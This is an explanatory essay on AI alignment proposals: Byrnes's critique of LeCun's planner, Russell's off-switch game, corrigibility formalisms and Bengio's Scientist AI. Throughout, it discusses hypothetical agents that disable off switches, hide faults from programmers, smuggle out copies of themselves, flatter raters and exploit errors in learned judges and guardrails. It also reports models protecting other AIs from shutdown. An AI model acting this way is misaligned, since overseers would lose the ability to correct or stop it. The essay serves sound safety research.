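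He asks for a cost function and training environment that give strong reason to expect an agent that people can control or that cares about their welfare. The agent must also be able to do hard intellectual work, such as human-level scientific research. Without that condition the problem would be much easier, because a machine that can do very little is rarely dangerous.

### Hunger, pain and curiosity

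LeCun's 2022 paper suggests hunger, pain and curiosity as intrinsic costs. Byrnes argues that each gives an agent a reason to escape human control. Suppose the hospital's storeroom robot has a cost that rises as its battery runs down, and its world model predicts that the porters may forget to charge it over a long weekend. Plans that leave the charging to the porters then score worse than plans in which the robot flatters them into charging it, or finds a socket it can use without asking. Pain gives the robot a similar reason, because people can damage it or neglect its repairs. Curiosity does too, if the porters send it down the same corridor every day.

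Leaving out these three drives may not solve the problem. Byrnes argues that an agent may need curiosity to work at all, and that a useful assignment such as designing a better solar cell creates the same incentives. Treating the machines well may not be enough either. People feel hunger, pain and curiosity and still make good colleagues, but most people also have drives toward kindness and friendship. Byrnes notes that sociopaths also get hungry, but do not become kind when others treat them well.

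This part of the critique applies to any planner, not just LeCun's, that looks far enough ahead and whose world model covers what people might do to it. A robot that plans 30 seconds ahead and predicts only the positions of crates and workers will not find a plan for outwitting the workers. A planner that can find such plans will still reject them if other costs weigh heavily enough against them. Byrnes accepts this, but he expects an agent with both selfish and kind drives to be torn, as people are, and sees no strong reason to think the kind drives would win.

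### The 2019 exchange

LeCun had faced this argument before. In 2019, he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in *Scientific American* that intelligence does not create a drive to dominate. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019) reproduces the Facebook dispute that followed.

Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, answered with a toy model. A robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human may switch the robot off before it succeeds, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. If the reward is 1 and the human intervenes with probability *p*, the robot's average reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button. The robot therefore maximizes its reward by pressing the button whenever *p* is above zero, although nobody has given it hatred, ambition or a survival instinct.

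LeCun replied that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build such a machine without safeguard terms in its objective, and compared it to building a car without brakes. He is right in the toy model. If pressing the button carries a penalty *c*, pressing it is worth only 1 − *c*, and the robot leaves the human alone whenever *c* is larger than *p*. A penalty above 1 is always enough. But the penalty covers only one way of keeping people from stopping the robot. Richard Mallah, who joined the discussion, said there were too many such caveats to add each one to an objective. He also expected commercial pressure to sell the machines before they were safe enough.

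Zador doubted that attacking people would be a robot's best plan, because they might retaliate and an all-powerful robot could protect itself in other ways, such as by putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. Zador's objection counts against stories in which robots exterminate humanity to fetch a cup of coffee, but under his alternative people would still lose control of the robot.

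LeCun also argued that the robot has no more reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee, and that a machine specialized in stopping rogue AI would beat a general one with similar computing power. But he relied mostly on the argument that people can correct a machine's objectives. Facebook, he said, had stopped maximizing clicks and later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell took this as proof of his own point, since the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun found the episode unremarkable. He argued that objectives must be updatable because nobody can foresee all their effects, and that builders can modify a machine's objective directly, which they cannot do with a person.

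Yoshua Bengio, who tried to summarize the dispute, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of fixing the problem, but Russell might not. He also suggested that the Facebook precedent may not apply to stronger systems, because more capable agents can better exploit the gap between the stated objective and the intended one. Each failure also does more damage, so people have less time and warning to react. This makes builders' ability to correct a mistake when they discover it more important to the dispute than whether they are foolish.

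### Kindness from video ratings

LeCun's 2022 paper has only a few phrases on the drives that should make an agent kind. The agent would find praise and human company rewarding, feel good when it perceives joy in people nearby, and find their pain unpleasant. Byrnes found this too vague to assess, so he worked out his own version and admitted that LeCun might have meant something else.

In his version, a robot first moves about more or less at random and records video. Hired raters then score the frames from 1 to 10 on five questions: is the robot interacting with humans, are nearby humans experiencing joy, is it in human company, is a human praising it, and is a human in pain? Engineers combine the answers, with pain counting against the total, and train a neural network to predict the result for any frame. Finally they freeze the network and install it in the intrinsic cost. With equal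 weights, the network estimates

score = interaction + joy + company + praise − pain

and the planner looks for actions that lead to high scores. An ordinary afternoon on a hospital ward might score 6 + 5 + 8 + 2 − 4 = 17. Byrnes imagines an AI that straps people into beds and keeps them on morphine and heroin drips until, in their delirium, they thank it over and over. If the network gives this scene 10 on each of the first four questions and 0 for pain, the total is 40, and no scene can score higher.

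Byrnes does not predict that an AI would do exactly this, and the example depends heavily on his guess about the design. Engineers could, for instance, add a question about consent. One commenter suggested scoring outcomes by how people today would judge them if they were properly informed and free of manipulation. Byrnes agreed that the first version is easy to improve. But he denies that anyone has a version good enough to justify confidence, and he bases this on a more general argument about trained networks.

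### Two out-of-distribution problems

A trained network is most reliable on inputs similar to its training data. For inputs unlike that data, which are called *out of distribution*, the network still returns a number, but that number may be badly wrong. Byrnes finds two places where such errors could ruin the agent's judgment.

The rating network learned from raters who saw frames of a robot flailing around, but it has to score whatever the agent later encounters, including scenes the agent itself has created. The critic, which estimates how much intrinsic cost a plan will bring in the long run, has a similar problem. It learns from costs the agent has already met, but an agent that can invent new technology will consider plans without precedent. Even a perfect rating network would not help if the critic misjudged where a plan leads. The real cost corrects the critic's estimate only after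 the agent has carried out the plan, which is sometimes too late. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the example of a plan to smuggle out a copy of the agent.

Byrnes calls both problems adversarial, with the AI as the adversary. Its search favors mistakes that make a plan look good, as with the worker kneeling behind the crate, so a more powerful search makes the same network more dangerous. Suppose that one plan in a million gets far too high a score by mistake. A planner that picks a single plan at random will almost never hit such an error, but one that compares ten million independently drawn plans has a better than 99.99 percent chance of finding at least one, and it will choose that plan because nothing else scores as well.

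Byrnes imagines, for the rating network, an AI that gets good scores by watching films of happy people. It starts making its own films and discovers that certain odd textures raise the score much further. This becomes a problem when people want to turn the film off.

In the 2019 debate, LeCun suggested that powerful AI systems could set the objectives of others, and compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one network judges what another produces. Bengio replied that optimizing the producer against a fixed judge does not work, because the producer ends up making only one kind of output. His reply is relevant here because a frozen rating network is also a fixed judge.

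LeCun's paper includes a critic, so the problem with the critic does not depend on Byrnes's guesses. That problem is smaller when the planner can simulate its whole task, as it could for moving one crate. The problem with the rating network arises wherever builders train a cost function on examples. A handwritten penalty for coming within a meter of a worker avoids this problem, but the builders would then have to specify the rest of the robot's good behavior by hand too.

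### Proposed repairs

One fix is to penalize plans that lead into unfamiliar territory. Byrnes sees some promise in this idea, but thinks the most obvious versions would cripple the agent's ability to learn and do research. In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (2026), he adds that developers would then be tempted to lower the penalty until the danger returned. This prediction is more convincing for an AI that does science than for a storeroom robot, because a hospital that only wants its crates moved could leave the penalty high.

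A commenter on the 2023 critique objected that the intrinsic cost would take the world model's internal variables as input, not raw video. That fits LeCun's paper better, and odd textures in an image might then matter less. Byrnes conceded that this could shrink the rating network's problem, but the raters would now have to label states that they cannot easily interpret. If a patient is physically comfortable but frightened, the right label may depend on whether the AI is representing the comfort or the fear. Roman Leventov, another commenter, suggested training separate networks to translate the states into readable text.

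Peter McCluskey asked why the labels had to come from human raters. He suggested that a model could learn from text and video to predict how a typical person would feel in a given situation. This is self-supervised learning, in which a network learns by predicting one part of its data from another. Byrnes answered that a network trained to predict the next frame of a video can only predict frames. Engineers still have to train it on labeled examples to get ratings from it, which gives them a better rating network but not a different kind of safeguard.

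He is right about the training method, but a much better rating network would matter. Current language models can give sensible moral reasons for refusing a harmful plan, and would be unlikely to approve of the drugged ward. In his 2026 post, Byrnes replies by imagining a resourceful person who is paid to get high scores from a language model acting as judge. After years of practice, she would probably be an expert at tricking it. A good judge therefore prevents the crude failures, but it remains unclear how well it would withstand a determined search for ways to fool it.

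Leventov developed his own suggestions in *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), which proposes adding an "altruism controller" to H-JEPA, the hierarchical version of LeCun's world model. The controller records how much of a plan's score normally comes from kind drives and how much from selfish ones such as saving power. Selfish drives can dominate when a robot opens a cabinet to look for a knife, but kind ones should dominate when it plans a whole day among people. If a plan departs from the usual pattern, the controller triggers a review at a higher level or has the configurator change the settings so that the actor proposes kinder plans.

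This could catch a robot that spends its day hoarding batteries, but it would probably miss the drugged ward, because the rating network scores that plan as extremely kind. Leventov acknowledges that the controller could fail and that the robot could tamper with it. He also proposes training parts of the critic to check whether plans show sound ethics, science and reasoning, although people disagree about all of these. Byrnes replied that he would not know what code to write even if only one person's opinion counted. In a follow-up, *Aligning an H-JEPA agent* (2023), Leventov considers training the system on plans from a well-behaved agent built on a language model, but anyone who had such an agent could use it instead of training another system.

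Another reply, from *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* (2022), is that explicit planning makes an agent easier to understand, because people could look at the outcomes it predicts and block a catastrophic plan before it acts. Byrnes commented that reading the world model would be extraordinarily hard, though even harder in other designs. He does see some value in separating the world model from the critic, because even if both are just unreadable numbers, researchers know where each one is and what it does, and can design interventions accordingly.

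### A cost module that nobody may modify

LeCun's 2022 paper rules out changing the intrinsic cost, whether through learning or outside modification, and LeCun (2023), in the slides for a talk at MIT, again called the guardrails immutable. This is hard to reconcile with his 2019 position that objectives must be updatable. Byrnes does not develop the point in his critique, but it follows from LeCun's own texts. It matters for steerability because nobody could correct a flawed rating network if modifying it were forbidden once builders had installed it.

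LeCun's design allows some adjustment through the configurator, which *Safety Implications* identifies as the only way for people to change the agent's motivations. But the configurator is meant to adjust only weights, so it can reduce the influence of a bad term but can't add a missing one. If the rating network favors sedated patients, engineers can set its weight to zero, but the robot will then stop taking pain into account as well as stop favoring sedation. The critic can learn, but it learns to predict the intrinsic cost, so it reproduces the errors of the intrinsic cost module.

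LeCun may mean only that the agent and outsiders cannot modify the module, and that its builders can replace it between versions. Leventov, commenting on the 2023 critique, reads immutability similarly, as very slow learning over successive releases. That would keep the system steerable but protect it less, because attackers could try to gain the power to change the module, and a capable planner might find ways to influence whoever held that power.

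Byrnes also argued in the comments that if a frozen cost module reads the world model's variables while the world model keeps learning, the variables can change their meaning. A guardrail fitted to a variable that once tracked nearby workers may later respond to something else. Leventov's answer is to slow down the world model's learning as well, perhaps so much that its higher levels barely change in five years. The agent would then lose much of the quick learning that LeCun designed the architecture to provide.

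A fixed module also doesn't protect against changes in its inputs. Another commenter pointed out that an agent can avoid learning about harm it has caused. If the cost depends on the pain the robot perceives, turning its camera away from an injured porter may lower the cost as effectively as calling a nurse.

### Trial and error in the sandbox

LeCun's general answer is trial and error. Byrnes calls this "the usual agent debugging loop" in his 2025 post, which responds to a similar proposal by the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton. Programmers train an agent, see what it does, switch it off if it misbehaves, change the reward or the environment, and try again. For example, one agent playing a boat-racing game collected points by spinning in circles while on fire. Programmers could respond by changing the reward so that the agent also earns points for reaching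 waypoints.

Byrnes thinks this method works well and will keep working for a while, but he argues that it fails once an agent plans well enough to foresee the programmers' intervention. Such an agent treats a likely shutdown as an obstacle like any other, and one way around it is to behave so that the programmers see nothing wrong.

That argument assumes that an agent has reason to protect its present objective. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes this, arguing that an agent that abandons a goal does not fail to take the necessary means to its goals, because it no longer has that one. That may be right about what rationality requires, but LeCun's planner scores predicted futures with the cost function it has now. If the world model predicts that a new cost function would leave the present task undone, plans that permit the change will score worse. Whether the planner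 resists then depends on how far ahead it looks, whether its world model covers changes to its own objectives, and whether another cost penalizes resistance.

Early agents might be too clumsy to hide their misbehavior, which would give people time to learn. Byrnes accepts this for the sake of argument, but doubts that people would know how to fix a fault just because they could see it. He cites a program that played tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board and won by requesting moves so far away that its opponents crashed. Programmers can patch each such trick in a closed game, but the objective still rewards only winning, and in the open world they may not get the chance to patch the next one.

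Specialists often get objectives wrong even for a fairly narrow task such as driving. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* applied eight simple sanity checks to reward functions published in leading venues and found flaws in nearly all of them. According to *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, experts typically arrive at such functions through an ad hoc search for whatever improves performance and speeds up learning. These findings are evidence that writing objectives is not yet a mature skill. They are weaker evidence against LeCun's method, because he expects flaws, and other researchers could find these ones by reading the papers. The method fails only if agents can conceal their faults before builders know how to prevent them, and the flaws in driving rewards don't show whether that will happen.

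### What Byrnes has added since

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes calls LeCun's analysis of the cost module "cursory and flawed", though he credits LeCun for having a proposal at all. He illustrates the difficulty with a penalty for lying, which sounds sensible but in practice is a penalty for getting caught lying, because the programmers' code can respond only to lies it detects.

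His companion post, *Reward Function Design* (2025), extends this to every reward that depends only on visible behavior and the state of the world. He expects such rewards to produce agents that pretend to cooperate while looking for chances to break the rules, and he wants some rewards to depend on what goes on inside the agent. LeCun's planner partly does this, because it scores predicted states before acting. Its cost function could in principle penalize a planned lie that no human would discover. But the cost function would first have to recognize the lie, and its training examples would only include lies that people had detected.

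By July 2026, Byrnes had widened his criticism to any general AI that chooses its actions by reinforcement learning or by search and planning. *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* names LeCun's AMI Labs among the companies building such AI. Byrnes mostly exempts language models, because they learn their behavior mainly by imitating human writing and pick up some ordinary decency from it. LeCun, by contrast, considers planners safer than language models. Byrnes argues that a planner pursues only what its cost function and critic lead it to pursue, and that nobody knows how to make them include people's welfare.

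Other researchers think arguments of this kind wrongly assume that reinforcement learning produces systems that maximize their reward. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* describes its author's regret at having spent thousands of hours on theorems about power-seeking because of that assumption. These researchers' objection has some force when a trained network acts from habit, but much less against LeCun's planner, which explicitly searches for the lowest predicted cost. The parts of Byrnes's critique that hold for planners in general, such as the problem that a planner searches for errors in learned scores, therefore apply especially to this design.

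Byrnes calls the approach terrifying but not certainly fatal. He thinks a suitable cost function probably exists, because he believes human brains also choose actions by reinforcement learning and search, and many people are kind. In the discussion of his 2023 critique, he guessed that the brain's version would take hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of simplified code, but nobody knows how to write that code.

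His latest attempt, *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), starts from two drives that he thinks humans have. "Sympathy Reward" makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy, and "Approval Reward" makes it pleasant to think that a friend approves of us. With sympathy alone, he again ends up with people on heroin drips, because an AI that only wants to maximize pleasure has no reason to let them live as they choose. He hopes that Approval Reward would also make the AI take pride in being honest and respecting others' wishes. But he worries that the AI might extend its sympathy to teddy bears or withhold it from humans, that it might be honest only when there is some chance of getting caught, and that its desire for results might eventually crowd out its virtues. These difficulties count against LeCun's 2019 claim that simple terms in the objective would easily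 prevent dangerous behavior, though one researcher's difficulties do not show that the problem is insoluble.

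## Rival proposals in which the AI is unsure of its goals or has none

Byrnes's critique applies to a machine whose builders must decide in advance what it should pursue. Two other participants in the 2019 debate with LeCun want to avoid that step. Stuart Russell would build a machine that tries to do what people want but starts out unsure what that is. Yoshua Bengio would start with a machine that only estimates probabilities and has no preferences about what happens.

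### Russell's uncertain assistant

Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, says nearly all AI research follows a "standard model", in which people write down an objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. LeCun's planner, which minimizes costs that its builders have fixed, fits this description. Russell thinks the standard model fails outside the laboratory because people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly.

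He proposes three principles instead. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences. It is initially uncertain what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them is what people do.

The mathematical version is called an assistance game. A human and a robot play for the same payoff, but only the human knows how the payoff depends on what happens. The robot starts with a probability for each possible payoff function and revises these probabilities as it watches the human. LeCun's idea of learning costs by observing people is similar, but in an assistance game the human also knows that the robot is learning and may try to teach it. For example, a hospital manager might turn down a cheap offer to show the purchasing agent that she cares about delivery times. According to Russell, a robot in such a game will generally avoid changing things whose value it doesn't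 know, so a storeroom robot would leave an unlabeled box where it is.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell, contains the most important result for controllability. Suppose the purchasing agent could switch the hospital to thinner, cheaper surgical gloves. It estimates a 0.8 probability that the gloves are good enough, which would make the order worth +10 to the hospital, and a 0.2 probability that they tear, which would make it worth −20. The agent can place the order at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the order and wait for the manager, who knows what the surgeons need and will either let the order through or switch the agent off.

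Acting at once: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

Deferring to the manager: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Deferring is worth twice as much because the manager stops only the bad order. If *U* is the unknown value of the action, acting yields the average of *U*, switching off yields 0, and deferring to a person who never errs yields the average of max(*U*, 0), which is at least as high as either. An uncertain robot therefore never does worse on average by leaving such a person in charge of the switch.

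The coffee robot in Russell's 2019 example gained from disabling the human because it was certain of its reward, so being switched off could only reduce that reward. The purchasing agent is unsure of its goal, so if the manager reaches for the switch, that is evidence that the order was a mistake. Nobody has to add a penalty for disabling the switch or foresee every way the agent might disable it.

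But managers make mistakes. Suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the gloves are good or bad. A good order then goes through with probability 1 − e, and a bad one with probability *e*:

Deferring: 0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.2 × e × (−20) = 8 − 12e

Deferring yields more than 4 only if *e* is below one third. If the manager is so tired that her decisions are no better than a coin flip, deferring yields 2, and the agent does better by ordering the gloves without her. The agent acts on its *estimate* of her error rate, so it will bypass even a manager with excellent judgment if it puts that rate above one third.

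The manager may also lack information. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber and colleagues (2025) found that when the human and the machine each see only part of the situation, the machine can have a reason to avoid shutdown even if the human is perfectly rational. If the agent has read about a fire at the old glove factory and can't tell the manager in time, it may expect her to block an order she would have approved had she known.

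### When the machine has learned enough

The agent defers because it is uncertain, and learning reduces its uncertainty. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to the gloves being good enough. The expected payoff is 30p − 20 from acting and 10p from deferring to a manager who never errs. If she errs with probability *e*, deferring is better than acting only while *e* is below 2(1 − p)/(2 − p).

| Agent's confidence in the gloves | Acting at once | Deferring to a perfect manager | Error rate above which deferring stops paying |
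|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

An agent that is 99 percent confident it is right gains nothing by deferring to a manager who is wrong one time in twenty. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Once the agent has learned all it expects to learn from people, it has no reason to let them correct it.

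If the agent's confidence is justified, this does little harm. A purchasing agent that knows what the surgeons need could skip the question, and everyone would be better off. The danger is an agent that is confident but wrong. Suppose it is 99 percent sure that such orders will turn out well, but only 80 percent do, and the manager errs 5 percent of the time. The agent calculates that acting yields 9.7 on average and deferring about 9.4, so it acts. In fact, acting yields 4 and deferring 7.4. The agent therefore skips the manager's correction when it would help the hospital most.

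An agent can end up in this position even if its reasoning is sound. If its initial list of possible preferences omits the true one, such as a surgeon's need to avoid an allergen nobody told it about, more evidence will only make it more confident in a wrong answer. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) makes this point and shows that errors in a robot's model of people can lead it to ignore their shutdown commands.

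Russell says that uncertainty matters only while more evidence can arrive. If nobody will ever answer the agent's question, it can average over the possibilities and treat the result as a definite objective. The order is then worth 4, so the agent places it. He also names two problems that his framework leaves open. One is how a machine should weigh the conflicting interests of several people, such as the manager and the surgeons. The other is how to keep it from changing people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, for instance by gradually getting the surgeons used to worse gloves.

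Russell's machine is not fully controllable, because it lets people stop it only while it believes they know something it doesn't. It is still an improvement on a machine with a fixed objective, because it would defer most when it is new, which is when its builders understand it least. But this protection may weaken as the machine becomes more capable and confident.

### Agents that accept shutdown whatever they believe

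Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong showed in *Corrigibility* (2015) that making an agent accept shutdown even when it is sure the shutdown is a mistake is harder than it sounds. Suppose the purchasing agent expects to earn 10 points by working, and its builders give it points for shutting down when someone presses a button. If shutting down earns 5 points, the agent has a reason to keep people away from the button, and if shutting down earns 15, the agent has a reason to alarm the manager so that she presses it.

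One repair is to adjust the shutdown reward so that it always equals the reward the agent would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. The agent then gains nothing by preventing or causing a shutdown. Soares and his colleagues showed that such an agent also plans as if nobody will ever press the button. If the button's cable is in the way of a new shelf, the agent cuts the cable. It also has no reason to give its helper agents a working button. Soares and his colleagues could not find a formula that met all their requirements, and they left the problem open.

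Later proposals make progress by assuming more about the agent. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Elliott Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between futures of the same length. Such an agent prefers filling many orders by Tuesday to filling few by Tuesday, and likewise for Friday, but has no preference between stopping on Tuesday and stopping on Friday. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent ignores the probability of lasting any given length of time. Hiding from the manager would make the agent more likely to last until Friday, but it gives that no weight. It doesn't hide, because hiding would mean filling fewer orders by whichever day it stops. The argument requires that resisting shutdown always makes the agent give up something it values, and that training produces these unusual preferences.

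Aran Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks the agent's objectives instead. Deference to people comes first, followed by keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, having little impact, and finally the task. Nayebi weights them so far apart that no gain on a lower objective can make up for a loss on a higher one, which is possible because the task reward has an upper limit. The same method would fix LeCun's storeroom robot. If no route could take more than 60 seconds, a flat penalty of 61 for coming within a meter of a worker would outweigh any time saved.

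Nayebi proves that such an agent accepts shutdown in the off-switch game, even when the human and the machine each see only part of the situation. He also bounds the chance of failure over many steps if the agent learns its objectives with small errors. But he proves that no general procedure can tell whether an agent that attackers have modified will ever break the rules. The guarantees also require measures of deference and truthfulness that are accurate in every situation the agent reaches. Byrnes's question of how anyone would write or learn such measures applies here too.

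### Why Bengio wants a machine without goals

Russell's machine still tries to bring about outcomes. Bengio thinks the most dangerous goals are ones that nobody chose, and that today's training methods produce them. *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) describes two ways this happens. Developers first train a model to imitate text written by people, who have goals of their own. Then they use reinforcement learning to reward the model for completing tasks and for pleasing the people or programs that rate its answers. Raters respond to flattery and can overlook scheming, so the model may learn to flatter them and hide what it is doing. Instrumental convergence may also lead it to act as if it wanted to survive.

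He finds it significant that some models have disobeyed instructions in order to protect *other* AI systems from shutdown. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he said that reward-seeking doesn't easily explain this behavior but imitation of people does, because people protect others like themselves.

In his 2025 talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio compares current AI training to training an actor, who learns to imitate people and please them. He would rather train AI to work like a psychologist, who tries to explain why people say what they say. LawZero, a nonprofit he co-leads, is developing such a system, which he calls Scientist AI. Its core is a predictor that takes a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that it is true.

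### Training the predictor

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account. It proposes using much the same text that developers use now, but labelling it differently. Most sentences would be labelled as *communication acts*, which are records of who said what, and when. A much smaller number, such as measurements, proofs and program outputs, would be labelled as facts. If many people write that the Earth is flat, the predictor learns that they wrote it and has to find the best explanation of why they did.

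Suppose a supplier writes that its gloves contain no latex. The training data then contain the true statement that the supplier *made this claim*. Whether the gloves really contain no latex is a *latent variable*, something the predictor cannot observe and has to infer. Its training always includes the truth of a claim among the possible explanations of why someone made it, so the predictor must commit to a probability. Say that half of all gloves are free of latex, and that suppliers make the claim for 98 percent of those and for 60 percent of the rest. Then

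P(no latex | claim) = (0.5 × 0.98) / (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.60) ≈ 0.62

A model that imitated suppliers would output "no latex" 79 percent of the time. An honest predictor, given that claim, would put the chance that it is true at 62 percent. That figure is a *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that follows from some initial assumptions and all the evidence. The training objective is lowest when the predictor's answers match the posterior.

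For harder questions, a second component called the Explainer suggests statements that might help, such as "the supplier has failed a laboratory test". The predictor estimates how likely each statement is and averages over them. People can read the statements to see partly how the system reached its answer.

The safety case depends mainly on a rule about what training may reward, which Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariance. Developers may train the predictor to forecast the consequences of its own answers, but they may never reward it because an answer had good consequences. They also may not choose between two versions by checking which did better in use. Results from the field may enter the dataset only for a later training run, as ordinary observations. A forecaster trained this way might know that announcing a glove shortage would make the wards hoard gloves, but its training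 would not have favored announcements that lead to hoarding or ones that prevent it.

This is still a set of requirements, with no finished algorithm for labeling the text. A system that only reads may also be unable to learn what causes what. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that nobody can work out the correct causal model from correlations without making causal assumptions or taking actions. The predictor's data would include experiments in which other people took the actions, so it could learn from a drug trial without running one. For questions that nobody has tested, it would have to rely on its assumptions, and an honest answer might often be "I don't know."

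The predictor might also contain information that its answers don't reveal. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, accepts this but holds that the predictor will not lie, so people can trust it when it expresses high confidence. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have only partly solved this problem, because the network may contain beliefs that it cannot put into words.

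### Using a predictor to check agents

In the near term, Bengio would place the predictor between an existing agent and the world. When the agent proposes an action, the predictor estimates how likely the action is to cause harm, and a simple program blocks it if the risk is too high. The predictor needs no goals of its own because it only has to make a prediction. In his 2025 talk, Bengio compares the agent to a prisoner and the predictor to a guard. The prisoner can be deceptive as long as the guard is not, which is why Bengio does not want to use one powerful agent to guard another.

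The 2026 paper gives an exact rule for deciding whether to release one of the predictor's own answers. The system withholds an answer if releasing it, rather than staying silent, would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by at least a threshold α. If α is 0.5, the system withholds an answer that raises the chance of harm from 1 percent to 3 percent, an increase of 1.12 in log-odds, but releases one that raises it from 1 percent to 1.2 percent, an increase of 0.18. Ten answers of the second kind would raise the chance of harm to about 6 percent if their effects on the log-odds add up. Bengio and colleagues recognize this problem and treat the safety of the whole sequence as a separate condition that developers would have to check.

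Their rule also treats doing nothing as the cautious choice, which is wrong when an agent has canceled one saline contract but not yet signed the next. They note that checking an agent's actions requires a conservative fallback for such cases.

This design changes the question that Byrnes put to LeCun. Designers would describe harm in ordinary language instead of writing code for kindness, and the predictor would consider several readings of the description. If a plan would leave patients comfortable but terrified, and "harm" might well cover terror, the estimated risk goes up. Bengio and colleagues admit that a definition of harm that could withstand pressure from an optimizer would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They say theirs can be imperfect because only the guardrail and their own analysis use it. This answer is fair for a predictor that answers questions, but weaker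 when a capable agent is looking for plans that the guardrail will pass.

### How likely training is to go wrong

Even with an honest objective, training might by accident produce a predictor that calls dangerous things safe. The paper's main theorem limits the probability of this:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

If randomly initialized predictors were sorted into groups with about the same training error, *R* would be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

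Assuming *C* exists, the proof takes only a few lines, so the argument depends on whether *C* and *R* are both small. Bengio and colleagues expect *C* to be small because training never rewards consequences and so does not select for dangerous predictors. They expect *R* to be small because the harms they consider require many coordinated mistakes. For example, they imagine a predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot and would have to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users to cause widespread harm. If 1 percent of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

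That figure has the same weakness as LeCun's formula for errors in language models, because mistakes often share a cause. A predictor that underrates the danger of slowly growing emotional dependence could misjudge all 10,000 turns the same way. If one predictor in ten thousand had this blind spot, *R* would be at least 10⁻⁴, however many turns the harm required. The authors say their theorem does not assume independence and the figure is only illustrative. They also warn that dangerous predictors would be more common if the harmful mistakes hardly affected the training error.

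In practice, nobody can compute *C* or *R* directly. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes training many predictors and searching those with similar error for dangerous ones. This search could refute the claim that *R* is small by finding many dangerous predictors, but it could not prove the claim even if it found none. The theorem measures danger relative to the ideal posterior, so it offers no protection against hazards for which the data contain no evidence. The paper concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. The theorem supports that conclusion only under these conditions, and no experiment has yet tested them on a working system.

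### A predictor in a loop

A well-known objection to such proposals is that a few lines of code can turn a good predictor into an agent. Raymond D, commenting on an earlier version of the proposal, gives the example of a network that rates chess moves. The network is only a classifier as long as people read its ratings, but if a program always plays the highest-rated move, the same network plays chess to win. He thinks the proposal does push away from agency and calls the direction promising, but he doubts that anyone can draw a sharp line between agents and non-agents.

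*Steering systems* describes how to build such a loop for the real world. One component predicts what an action will lead to, another scores the result, and a third suggests which actions are worth considering. None of them pursues a goal by itself. A short program connects them, searches possible sequences of actions and carries out the promising ones. A single developer could write that program, whereas training the components might take hundreds of engineers. The system could therefore become dangerous when somebody installs a better predictor, even if every component had passed its safety tests.

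A predictor can affect the world even without such a program. If the hospital's system forecasts a saline shortage, the wards may hoard saline and cause one, while a forecast of no shortage may keep them calm and prevent one. Either forecast can come true, so accuracy alone can't determine which one the system should give. Bengio and colleagues assign this choice to the surrounding program, which must use explicit criteria that people can inspect, such as preferring the forecast with the lower risk of harm.

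They also give a formal condition meant to prevent a predictor from steering through its forecasts. In one example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, partly depending on what the system forecasts. A predictor that met the condition could not push the number toward 5 from both sides, because it would have to pull just as hard toward −5. But it could still hold the number at 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. They have not yet worked out how many kinds of steering the condition rules out.

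Bengio accepts that people can turn his predictor into an agent, and he now intends to do so himself. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he explains that one can ask the predictor how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, then choose actions based on the answers. For the hospital, a program would query the predictor for the probability that each possible order would keep the wards supplied without harming anyone, then place the order with the highest probability.

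Much like LeCun's agent, this one has a model that predicts outcomes, an explicit goal, a guardrail and a search over actions. It also has the problem that Byrnes found in LeCun's design, which is that a search for high scores will also find the predictor's mistakes. Bengio acknowledges this danger and compares it to a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safety training. If the part that proposes actions is much smarter than the guardrail, it may find actions that the guardrail wrongly approves. Part of his answer is that the predictor will also estimate how reliable its answers are, so that the system can reject any plan it can't judge reliably. That helps if the estimates are accurate, but a search could still find cases in which the predictor is confident and wrong.

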